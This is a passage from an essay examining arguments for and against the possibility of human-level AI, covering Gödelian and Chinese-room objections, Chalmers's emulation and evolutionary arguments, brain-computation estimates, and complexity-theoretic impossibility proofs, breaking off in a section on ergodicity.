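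Neither principle has been a settled part of physics. Deutsch wrote that the question whether nature obeys his must remain open until we understand the universe better, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the weaker one as open too. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation could start from a computable state and go on to behave in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. But nobody knows whether such a starting state is physically possible. Step 2 is therefore a conjecture, though a reasonable one, since nobody has shown that any real system violates it. (Jobst Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, also object that nobody can obtain the models that a simulation of the brain would need, but this bears on the attainability premise.)

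### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some philosophers think they can prove that minds do something no computer can. The most famous attempt relies on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system strong enough for simple arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved.

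For each system, Gödel constructed a statement of arithmetic that amounts to "this statement has no proof in this system". If the system contained a proof of the statement, one could use that proof to derive the statement's negation too, so the system would be inconsistent. If the system is consistent, then, the statement has no proof in it and is therefore true.

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, argued that every machine is a physical version of some formal system, so for any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, there is a statement that the machine can't prove but that we can see is true. Engineers could add this statement to the machine as an axiom, but the enlarged system would have another statement it couldn't prove. Lucas concluded that minds are essentially different from machines.

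The difficulty is in the words "we can see". Suppose engineers build a machine that produces exactly the statements of arithmetic that a mathematician called Ann would ever accept. Gödel's reasoning shows that if the machine is consistent, its special statement is true. But the machine can prove this conditional as well as Ann can. To assert the statement itself, Ann has to know that the machine is consistent. Since its output is the same as hers, she has to know that her own arithmetical beliefs are consistent.

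Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If Ann is such a machine, she can't prove that she is consistent, and so can't prove the special statement either. Lucas's argument requires her to know that she is consistent, but gives no independent reason to think that she does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* lists this among the main objections, along with the possibility that people are inconsistent. Careful people have been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell pointed out in a 1902 letter that they led to a contradiction.

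A defender of Lucas could say that people who notice a contradiction take something back, whereas an ordinary inconsistent system can prove anything. This is true, but programmers can write a program that takes things back too. Even if Lucas were right, the gap he describes might matter little for AGI, because hardly anyone's work involves certifying the Gödel statement of an enormous program. A machine that failed only at this would still match people across nearly all cognitive tasks.

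The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose takes the argument further. He holds that mathematical understanding depends on quantum processes in the brain that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, machines could fall short of humans in much more than logic, and step 2 would be false. *Zuse's Thesis, Gandy's Thesis, and Penrose's Thesis* (Copeland, Shagrir and Sprevak, 2018) treats Penrose's claim that the physical universe is partly uncomputable as an open empirical hypothesis. That doesn't make it likely, and his view of the brain also requires that neurons use uncomputable processes. Physicists and biologists have not established that such processes exist in nature or that neurons use them.

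### Skill without rules

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, based his argument on everyday skills such as driving. Learner drivers follow rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but experienced drivers just see what the situation calls for. If you try to write down what they know as rules, each rule has exceptions. For example, the rule that you brake when the car in front brakes doesn't hold if you are about to overtake it, or if there is a lorry close behind you. You then need further rules to decide which exception applies, and those have exceptions too. Dreyfus concluded that skill doesn't consist of rules, and that programs made of rules would never have it.

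This was a good objection to the AI of Dreyfus's time, when programmers tried to write down facts and rules about the world explicitly. It is much weaker against neural networks, because nobody gives them rules about driving. A computer running a network follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, much as a driver's neurons obey the laws of chemistry without containing a rule about lorries. Dreyfus allowed that the brain might be a mechanical system of this kind. He also thought that human understanding depends on having a body and human concerns. If so, the machine might have to be a robot with needs of its own, which would make it harder to build, but not impossible.

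### Machines that aren't classical computers

Chalmers's general reply to Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus is that a machine doesn't have to be a classical computer, or even a computer at all. If the brain relies on strange quantum processes, then people could in principle build a device that relies on them too. Lucas similarly allowed that people might one day make a thing of silicon with a mind of its own, though he wouldn't have called it a machine.

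This reply saves the possibility premise, but anyone who relies on it can no longer use the three-step argument to show that a computer could match a person. If Penrose were right, the chips in today's data centres would be the wrong kind of hardware in any quantity, and the continuation premise would probably be false.

The reply also makes the possibility premise easier to satisfy than most people intend. If a machine is any physical thing that people make, brain tissue grown in a laboratory might qualify. Chalmers remarks that the standard method of creating human-level intelligence is biological reproduction. The premise is worth arguing about only if "machine" excludes such biological cases, and it's not obvious where to draw the line.

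### Behaviour without understanding

Searle and Ned Block accept, at least for the sake of argument, that a machine could behave as people do, but they deny that this would be enough for it to have a mind.

In Searle's "Chinese room", a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out other characters as the book instructs, and passes back answers that a native speaker would find natural, though he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running the rule book as a program would have nothing that the man lacks, so Searle concludes that running a program can't by itself produce understanding, because a program works on the form of symbols and form isn't sufficient for meaning.

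Many critics reply that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole room might understand Chinese even though he doesn't, just as a person can understand Chinese though no single neuron does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics can respond that he now contains a second mind that does, but this is hard to believe. We also don't know how far to trust our intuitions here, because no one could memorise a rule book anywhere near the required length.

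Block's simpler machine stores a sensible reply to every conversation that could occur within some time limit. It would pass any typed test of that length, yet it only looks up the conversation so far and gives the stored reply. Block thinks this machine obviously isn't intelligent. If he is right, intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

Block's argument is convincing as a point about the meaning of "intelligence", but it is less of a worry for machines that anyone might build. His list, like the table of AIXI's actions, would soon need more entries than there are atoms in the universe. A machine small enough to exist would have to work out most of its replies, so good answers to a wide range of unexpected questions are decent evidence that it is doing more than looking them up.

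### Judging by behaviour

Chalmers thinks that Searle's and Block's objections fail, because a system that copied the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would also copy the important aspects of the mind. But his argument about AI would be unaffected even if they were entirely right about understanding, because he measures intelligence by behaviour and dispositions to behave. A machine that produced the designs, proofs and battle plans that a brilliant person would produce would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

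Dispositions include what a system would do in situations that never arise. A machine that passed one examination by luck wouldn't qualify, because it would have failed most others it could have been given. The drawback is that a test can only sample a machine's dispositions, so the machine might do well on the test and badly elsewhere.

On the behavioural reading, the argument also supports no conclusion about whether the machine understands, feels or is conscious, so it does not help anyone decide whether switching the machine off would be wrong. The reading also implies that Block's machine is intelligent, at least in conversations within its time limit, which most people would find an odd use of the word. These drawbacks seem acceptable for predicting what machines will be able to do, but not if a writer argues for AGI in the behavioural sense and then describes the result as a mind.

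### A mind outside physics

The behavioural reading doesn't answer the objection that part of the mind is not physical and affects what people do. René Descartes held a view of this kind. If this is true, the brain is only part of what produces intelligent behaviour, and a perfect simulation of the brain might behave like someone in a coma.

The best argument for this view begins with consciousness. Nobody has explained in physical terms why tasting coffee feels like anything. Yet people talk about the taste, so it would be strange if the experience had no effect on what they said. If experience is non-physical and affects speech, then something non-physical affects how our bodies move.

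Dualism threatens the possibility premise only if the non-physical part of the mind affects behaviour and people can neither imitate its effects nor create another such part. If consciousness accompanied brain activity without influencing it, a machine without consciousness could behave just as we do. If consciousness influenced the brain in a regular way, a program might reproduce that influence without the experience. Chalmers, who is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, sees little reason to think the role of consciousness would be impossible to imitate.

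An outside influence on the brain should also leave traces, because some neurons would fire without a physical cause. Nobody has established a case of this. Chalmers thinks the evidence favours a mechanical brain but doesn't entirely settle the matter. This seems right, since neuroscientists have never traced all the physical causes of even one spoken sentence.

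## Do the human brain and its evolution show that people can build such a machine?

If the brain is a mechanism, then physical processes have already produced human-level intelligence at least once. Chalmers gives two arguments that people can therefore produce it too: people will be able to copy the brain, and they can achieve what evolution achieved. Both support the attainability premise, that people can find and afford a way to make such a machine.

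### The emulation argument

By "emulation" Chalmers means a simulation of a system's internal processes that is detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the system behaves. His argument goes like this:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine, before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Step 1 is the mechanical view of the brain, and step 3 is nearly true by definition if we judge intelligence by behaviour, so the argument depends mainly on step 2.

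Chalmers supports step 2 partly with the principle that computers can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. Even if that is true, it shows only that emulation is possible. Simulating every molecule in a brain might need more computers than anyone could build, and someone would first have to locate the molecules. He also argues that biologists have become better at understanding and simulating living machines, and he sees no sign of a limit. This argument is more relevant, but steady progress towards a distant goal can still take a very long time.

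Step 2 is easier to believe because Chalmers allows centuries for it. In a later reply to his critics, he guesses that people will simulate individual brain cells and their connections very well by the end of this century. He allows another century for whatever else matters inside the cells and in the brain's overall layout, and one more for the body and its surroundings. By these estimates, which he admits are rough, emulation might not arrive until about 2300.

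Several critics objected to this step in a symposium on the paper. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, reports that the philosopher and cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denied that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and thought that the brain and its evolution might be too complex for people to imitate any time soon. Chalmers answers the point about complexity by saying that his argument allows centuries for the work. The point about microphysics seems less damaging, because intelligence can't depend on what every molecule does. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen objected that a brain can't be separated from its environment. Chalmers replies that one could simulate the environment as well, though this would take more computation.

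Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, argued that people would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could design a more intelligent one. Emulating a brain might avoid this requirement, at least up to the human level. People might copy a brain without a theory of thought, just as a photocopier can copy a page of Finnish without containing any Finnish grammar. But a photocopier works because all the information on the page is in the ink. To copy a brain, people would need to know which of its details hold the relevant information, and neuroscientists don't yet know this.

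### Niagara Falls

AI Impacts gives an example of something that a brain might be as hard to reproduce as: the water going over Niagara Falls in the last ten minutes. Nobody can work out where each drop has to go from the phrase "Niagara Falls over the last ten minutes". Even with a fairly good list of where the drops go, small errors would grow, and the copy would soon look quite different from the original.

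AI Impacts also mentions hash functions, which turn any text into a short string of characters. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but finding a text that produces a given string may be hopeless, even though such a text exists and anyone could check it in an instant.

AI Impacts assumes without argument that intelligence is different. One plausible reason is that many different brains can produce it. Billions of people are intelligent even though their brains are wired differently, whereas reproducing the last ten minutes of Niagara requires one exact arrangement of water. Building an intelligent machine may therefore be more like building a waterfall, which people can do, than like reproducing those ten minutes. Small errors also matter less, since people lose brain cells throughout their lives and go on thinking.

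This answers the worry about exactness better than the worry about search. Programs for general intelligence could be numerous but so rare among all possible programs that we would never find one, even though we would recognise one if we saw it. AI Impacts points out that people's ability to make human brains by having children doesn't show that they can make anything else as intelligent. A better sign is that AI systems already write and recognise images.

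### The evolutionary argument

Evolution found such a design by searching, and Chalmers builds his other argument on this:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI, before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

He suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to the word "produced" in both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution had supernatural help, or an extraordinary amount of luck, then has to reject the premise about what evolution did.

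The argument depends on people being able to build what evolution produced. Chalmers reasons that evolution works without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to get the same result much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight, which birds, bats and insects achieved long before people built aeroplanes. But evolution also produced oak trees, and nobody can build an oak tree from raw chemicals. Foresight is an advantage, but evolution operated across a whole planet for billions of years.

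Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two ways of filling the gap. One is to argue that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely difficult, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. This argument needs a separate reason for confidence in engineers. If we were confident enough in them, we wouldn't need the argument, because we would expect them to solve even problems that evolution couldn't.

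The other way is to repeat evolution on computers. Programmers would start with a population of simple programs, test them, copy the best with random changes, and continue until something intelligent appeared. This requires less ingenuity but a great deal of computing.

Both versions assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. It might seem that our own existence proves this.

### Why our existence proves less than it seems to

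Shulman and Bostrom compare the hypothesis that intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with the hypothesis that it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In both cases, every species that evolves far enough to ask how often intelligence evolves will find that it evolved on its own planet. Similarly, a reporter who interviews only lottery winners will learn that all of them won, whether the odds were one in ten or one in ten million. This is an observation selection effect, which means that how we get the evidence guarantees part of what it will be.

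How much the effect matters depends on a dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Suppose God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know all this, and you find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, such as everyone whom God created. If the coin landed heads, all of them are in the first ten rooms, whereas only 1% are if it landed tails. Your room number is therefore a hundred times more likely given heads, and the probability of heads is 100/101.

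The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. Before you see your room number, you should consider tails a hundred times more likely than heads, because tails would create a hundred times as many people. Seeing the number then favours heads by the same factor, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails are equally likely.

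If we apply self-sampling to all evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because they would all observe the same thing whether it was easy or hard. Under self-indication, our existence strongly favours easy evolution, which would produce about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us and so becomes more likely, relative to hard evolution, by the same factor. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favoured hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, someone using self-indication should still risk ten billion dollars to win one cent by betting that evolution was not hard.

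It is odd to learn so much from self-indication without studying any fossils. The assumption has other odd results too. If you assign any nonzero probability to there being infinitely many observers like you, you have to become certain that there are. Chalmers is still fairly sympathetic to the assumption. Anyone who isn't has to search the history of life for evidence unaffected by the selection effect.

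### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our own ancestors, but not among other animals. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a worm-like creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools as well. A captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. If such brains needed enormous luck to evolve, we wouldn't expect to find them on several branches of the tree of life.

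Shulman and Bostrom think that this counts against there being any extremely difficult step between the first nervous systems and brains like a crow's. But it can't rule out luck that all these animals share. Nervous systems seem to have evolved only once among their ancestors, and the common ancestor may have had some inconspicuous gene that made large brains possible later. Something similar happened with eyes, which evolved separately in many animals but all use light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had.

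Crows also provide little evidence about how hard it is to get from a crow's abilities to a person's. No other living species has done this, but that is weak evidence that it is hard, because once one species has technology, it takes over the niche and drives its rivals to extinction, as people did with the other hominids. A crow's brain may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, just as the methods of chess programs didn't extend to other kinds of thinking.

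### The timing of evolution

The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and the Sun will probably make it uninhabitable in a little over a billion years. Human intelligence therefore appeared about 80% of the way through the time available. The physicist Brandon Carter took this as a sign that intelligence is rare. If intelligence usually evolved much faster, we would expect to have appeared earlier. So the usual time is either close to the lifetime of a habitable planet, which would be a coincidence, or far longer, in which case we were lucky.

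But the same dates limit how many lucky events our history could have required. A step is "hard" if it would normally take longer than the planet has. The economist Robin Hanson compares the history of life to picking a row of locks by trial and error within an hour, when we hear only from people who succeed. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ, so among the planets that complete all *n* in time, the fraction that finish in the first 80% of it is 0.8ⁿ. This is 51% for three hard steps and 21% for seven, the figure Hanson obtained. For twenty it is about 1%, and for a hundred it is about one in five billion. If our history had depended on dozens of hard steps, we would almost certainly have arrived later than we did.

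This limits the number of hard steps but not how hard any of them was. A single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit the dates. Shulman and Bostrom infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. If there was one, engineers may have to find it themselves.

On balance, the record moderately supports the evolutionary argument for the development of brains, but supports it much less for the origin of neurons. The development of brains matters more for AI, because engineers don't need to reinvent the neuron by chance. They can already simulate simplified neurons, although these may leave out something important. Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary to the emulation argument because of doubts about complexity and about observers.

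Prinz's objection in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* also depends on reasoning about one's own place in the world. He says that Chalmers's argument proves "both too much and too little". He argues that if superintelligent machines are likely, they have probably appeared already and run huge numbers of simulations of people, so we are probably simulated ourselves. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we could build anything that threatened them. Chalmers replies that such beings would probably leave most of their simulations running unwatched, as scientists do now, and so would have little reason to interfere. Even if Prinz were right, this would be a defeater, not evidence that we lack the ability to build AI.

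### How much computation a brain does

The human brain's existence doesn't show how much computation it would take to match it. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), estimates how much would be enough to do everything the brain can do. Carlsmith measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and speed in FLOP per second.

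His main method is to count signals. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, connected by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that pass signals between them. He finds it most plausible that each neuron fires once every one to ten seconds, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP to model the effect of each signal, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. He thinks this range probably covers learning too.

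Other methods give different estimates. Scaling up neural networks that imitate the retina to the size of the whole brain gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not to be enough for the task, and that there is less than a 10% chance that it requires more than 10²¹. He consulted more than 30 experts, but emphasises that the science is far from settled.

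These are estimates of what would be enough, and a cleverer design might need less. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a bridge. If an existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough for a bridge like it, but someone might build one with half as many.

Computers of that speed already existed when he was writing. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about a billion dollars, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. But his estimate assumes the right software, which he says may be very hard to create. Earlier forecasters, including Moravec, had tried to predict when AI would arrive by estimating when computers would become as fast as brains. This method left out the computation needed for training, which requires running a system over and over. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself in training.

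### One lifetime of computation

In 2020 Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra used his work to estimate how much computation it would take to train "transformative" AI. According to a guide to her report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's growth, she treated the brain as a "proof of concept", reasoning that whatever computation went into "training" it can train a general intelligence. She proposed six interpretations of this idea, known as biological anchors. The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons.

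Thirty-two years is almost exactly 10⁹ seconds. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the lifetime anchor is therefore

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP.

GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP to train, which is less than this. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok 4 (2025) about 5 × 10²⁶. The table compares GPT-4 and Grok 4 with a lifetime of brain computation at several possible speeds.

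| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Lifetime total (FLOP) | GPT-4's training compared with a lifetime | Grok 4's training compared with a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times as much | 50,000 times as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 times as much | 500 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth as much | 5 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 as much | 1/2,000 as much |

If Carlsmith's central estimate is roughly right, developers have been using more computation to train models since at least 2023 than a brain performs during a human upbringing. GPT-4 didn't match people across nearly all cognitive tasks, so that much computation was not enough with the methods of the time. Those methods lacked something about how brains learn or what they start with. This fits Chalmers's 2010 claim that the bottleneck was "software, not hardware".

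The comparison suggests that the right algorithm would run on equipment people already have, which should make us more confident that they can afford such a machine. It doesn't indicate how long they will take to find that algorithm. The comparison could also be wrong, because the brain may do far more computation than Carlsmith thinks, as the last row of the table allows. Or a lifetime may be the wrong thing to count, because a newborn's brain already contains the results of evolution.

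### What the search might cost

Evolution passes on its results mainly through the genome. The human genome has about three billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it can hold at most six billion bits, or 750 megabytes, and most of that has nothing to do with the brain. This suggests that the missing algorithm isn't enormous, though the genome also needs a cell to read it. But a short algorithm can still be hard to find, just as a single sentence can be hard to recover from its hash.

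Shulman and Bostrom estimated what it would cost to find the algorithm as evolution did. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, and giving each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly makes 10²⁴. They multiply this by ten to cover all other animals. Running 10²⁵ neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year, at 1,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, would take

10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP per second.

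Their estimates range from 10³¹ with simpler models of neurons to 10⁴⁴ with more detailed ones. (Their own inputs seem to put the lower end nearer 10³⁴, but this makes little difference to the argument.) The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. At the rate computers were then improving, it would have taken another century to reach even the bottom of the range.

Over a year, the lowest figure comes to about 3 × 10³⁸ FLOP, or 600 billion times Epoch's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Cotra's evolution anchor also falls within the range, although she counted nematode worms instead of insects and treated all other animals as negligible.

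Engineers could certainly search more efficiently than evolution did. Evolution wasn't directed at intelligence, and much of the process went into things like immune systems, or into producing the same lethal mutations again and again. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good way to tell which. An evolution-sized search could also take more computation than the estimate, which leaves out simulating the animals' environment. And if intelligence on Earth was a fluke, programmers might have to simulate evolution on a vast number of planets before it produced intelligence again.

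In practice, AI developers have taken a different approach. As Carlsmith points out, training turns computation and data into software that nobody would know how to write directly. So people only have to discover a training method that will find the rest of the algorithm. The evidence since 2020 suggests that they have been getting better at finding such methods. Cotra's forecast put AGI around the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, concludes that this date was much too late, mainly because she expected better algorithms to make computation about 30% more effective each year, when the actual figure was nearer 200%.

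The retrospective also found that the choice of anchors mattered surprisingly little, since keeping only the most plausible one, based on the human brain, barely changes her forecast. But both the original forecast and the corrected one assume that some amount of computation in this range will be enough. The brain makes this assumption reasonable but doesn't prove it, because the brain learns by a different algorithm from those used to train machines.

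### How far emulation has come

Emulation would avoid the search by copying the algorithm from the brain. Progress has been slow even for very small animals. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986. Researchers have since built simulated worms that crawl, but nobody has reproduced the animal's full range of behaviour. A map of connections doesn't record how strong they are or how they change with experience. In 2023 a team at Princeton stimulated neurons one at a time in living worms and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the map, partly because neurons also send chemical signals outside the mapped connections.

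The fruit fly has been a more encouraging case. In 2024 a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Another group used the map to build a simulation with identical, very simple model neurons. It correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and extends its proboscis to feed. So at least some behaviour seems to depend mostly on the wiring, though this feeding reflex is only a small part of what a fly does.

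Mammals are much further off. In 2025 researchers published a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, well under 1% of its brain. Nobody has emulated a whole mouse brain. A human brain has about 700,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. Between 1986 and 2024 the size of the brains that biologists could map completely grew by a factor of about 460. If that rate continued, they would map a human brain early in the next century. This estimate is unreliable because it rests on only two data points and mapping has become much faster recently, but it is close to Chalmers's own guess for when the brain's cells and connections will be simulated well. Biologists would also need more than a map of the wiring to produce a working brain.

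## Has anyone proved that general intelligence cannot be learned from data?

Nobody can yet copy a brain, so the attainability premise currently depends on developers finding a training method that turns data into general intelligence. Two recent arguments are meant to prove mathematically that they can't. Neither relies on the mind having a non-physical part. One is that the learning problem is too hard for any computer to solve, and the other is that people and their surroundings are too changeable for any model to capture.

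### Dr Ingenia's problem

The claim that learning is too hard comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a machine that behaves like a person. Ingenia can draw examples from a perfect source, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program *A*, no longer than some fixed limit, for which

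Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*)

where the terms mean the following.

- *s* is a situation, written as a string of *n* bits.
- *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation *s*. |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| is therefore the chance of hitting on a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(*n*) is the margin by which the program has to beat chance. It can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of *n*.

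This requirement is very weak. Suppose there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark, and a person might give 10 of them. A random choice is human-like 1% of the time. If the margin is 1/*n*² and the situation takes 100 bits to describe, a program only has to be human-like 1.01% of the time. Ingenia's method can even fail most of the time, as long as its chance of success isn't negligible.

Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this is intractable. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, *n*. When *n* is 100, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, which a laptop can do in an instant. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, which would take a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second about 40,000 years. Raising *n* to 110 makes the *n*³ method take about a third longer and the 2ⁿ method about a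 thousand times longer.

### The reduction

The proof works by reduction. It shows that a fast solution to one problem would also give a fast solution to another that mathematicians already know to be hard. The hard problem here is called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw samples from some source, each consisting of a string of bits and a label of 0 or 1. You know in advance that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and you have to determine which is true.

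Shuichi Hirahara, a computer scientist, proved in 2022 that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are very different. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Encryption gives some idea of why the task is difficult. A well-encrypted message looks like random noise to anyone without the key, although a short program containing the key would decode it.

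The argument then goes like this:

1. Suppose Ingenia has a fast learning method that works.
2. Give it samples from the Perfect-vs-Chance source, with the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours. It returns a program.
3. Test this program on fresh samples. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If a perfect short program exists, at least one run will almost certainly have produced a program that beats chance. If no short program beats chance, even the best one will get only about half the labels right.
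5. So the best score reveals which case is true.

The testing takes little computation. On 100,000 fresh samples, a program that only guesses will almost never score above 50.6%, so one with a true accuracy of 51% should stand out. Ingenia's method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem quickly. Nobody has proved this is impossible, but most computer scientists believe it is, and if they are right, Ingenia has no such method.

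Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia theorem. They conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that may seem human but goes wrong in exponentially many situations. They think the developers of a system that looks very human-like haven't tested it critically enough. They also argue that building a mind in pieces wouldn't help, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and join them would have a quick way to build the whole.

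They argue partly against the claim that AGI is inevitable, which they say requires a procedure that provably finds AGI. But the claim that AGI will arrive doesn't require such a guarantee. An oil company can reasonably expect to find oil without a method that provably finds it wherever it exists.

### Arbitrary data and human data

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the source of the examples changes during the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce the problem, the examples come from human behaviour. In the proof, they can come from any source that a computer can sample quickly, and Step 2 works only if Ingenia's method can learn from every such source. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on Perfect-vs-Chance. We couldn't then tell from its failure which case was true,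 so there would be no contradiction.

The proof doesn't use any fact about people, so it would apply equally to other subjects. If we replace "what a person might do" with "the correct label for this photograph", the same reasoning would show that no machine can learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. Neural networks have classified these pictures successfully since 2012. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which only requires averaging the brightness.

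Van Rooij and colleagues proved a result about the worst case. In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) describes it as a proof that some patterns are unlearnable, given standard assumptions. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. To prove that human behaviour is unlearnable, one would have to show that it is one of the hard cases. A general problem can be hard even though many instances of it are easy. For example, suppose you have a row of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is up or switch 8 is down", and you want to know whether any setting meets all of them. This is NP-hard if the conditions can be any length, but a computer can solve it quickly if every condition mentions at most two switches.

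A person with pencil and paper can carry out any algorithm, so one might defend the theorem by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people who do this write down the intermediate steps, and an algorithm may be much easier to learn from examples that include them. If the examples leave out something essential, such as the secret key to a cipher, no machine could predict the results, but neither could another person, so the machine's failure wouldn't show that it lacks a human ability.

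A repaired proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also need to account for inductive bias, the kinds of pattern a learning method finds most easily. Despite the no-free-lunch theorems, a bias can help a great deal on real data. For example, the networks that first did well on ImageNet had a design suited to natural images.

Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the theorem. Van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion the same year in a paper for psychologists. In a Radboud University article about that paper, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, van Rooij maintains that no amount of training will bring AI systems even close to human-level cognition. She doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's objection there, and no repaired proof seems to have appeared.

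Even a repaired theorem might not rule out AGI. Intractability describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, and a method that takes 2ⁿ steps is still feasible when *n* is 30. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of human complexity are far too large for this, but the theorem doesn't include an estimate of their size. A machine also doesn't have to learn from examples of human behaviour to match people. AlphaGo Zero became better at Go than any person by playing against itself.

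### Ergodicity

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, revised 2025), Landgrebe and Smith use a different argument to reach a stronger conclusion, that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They reason that computers run mathematical models, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a person. They class people as complex systems, which are never in equilibrium, respond differently in different contexts, and have no fixed set of possible states. In their view, faster computers wouldn't help, because they would still have no adequate model to run.

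In a reply to their critics in October 2026, they base the formal part of this argument on ergodicity. A process is ergodic, with respect to some quantity, if the average of that quantity over one long run equals its average across many separate runs:

lim (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*] as *T* → ∞

The left-hand side is the average over time, and E[*X*] is the average across runs. Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense. One person who rolls it 6,000 times will average about 3.5, and so will 6,000 people who roll it once each.

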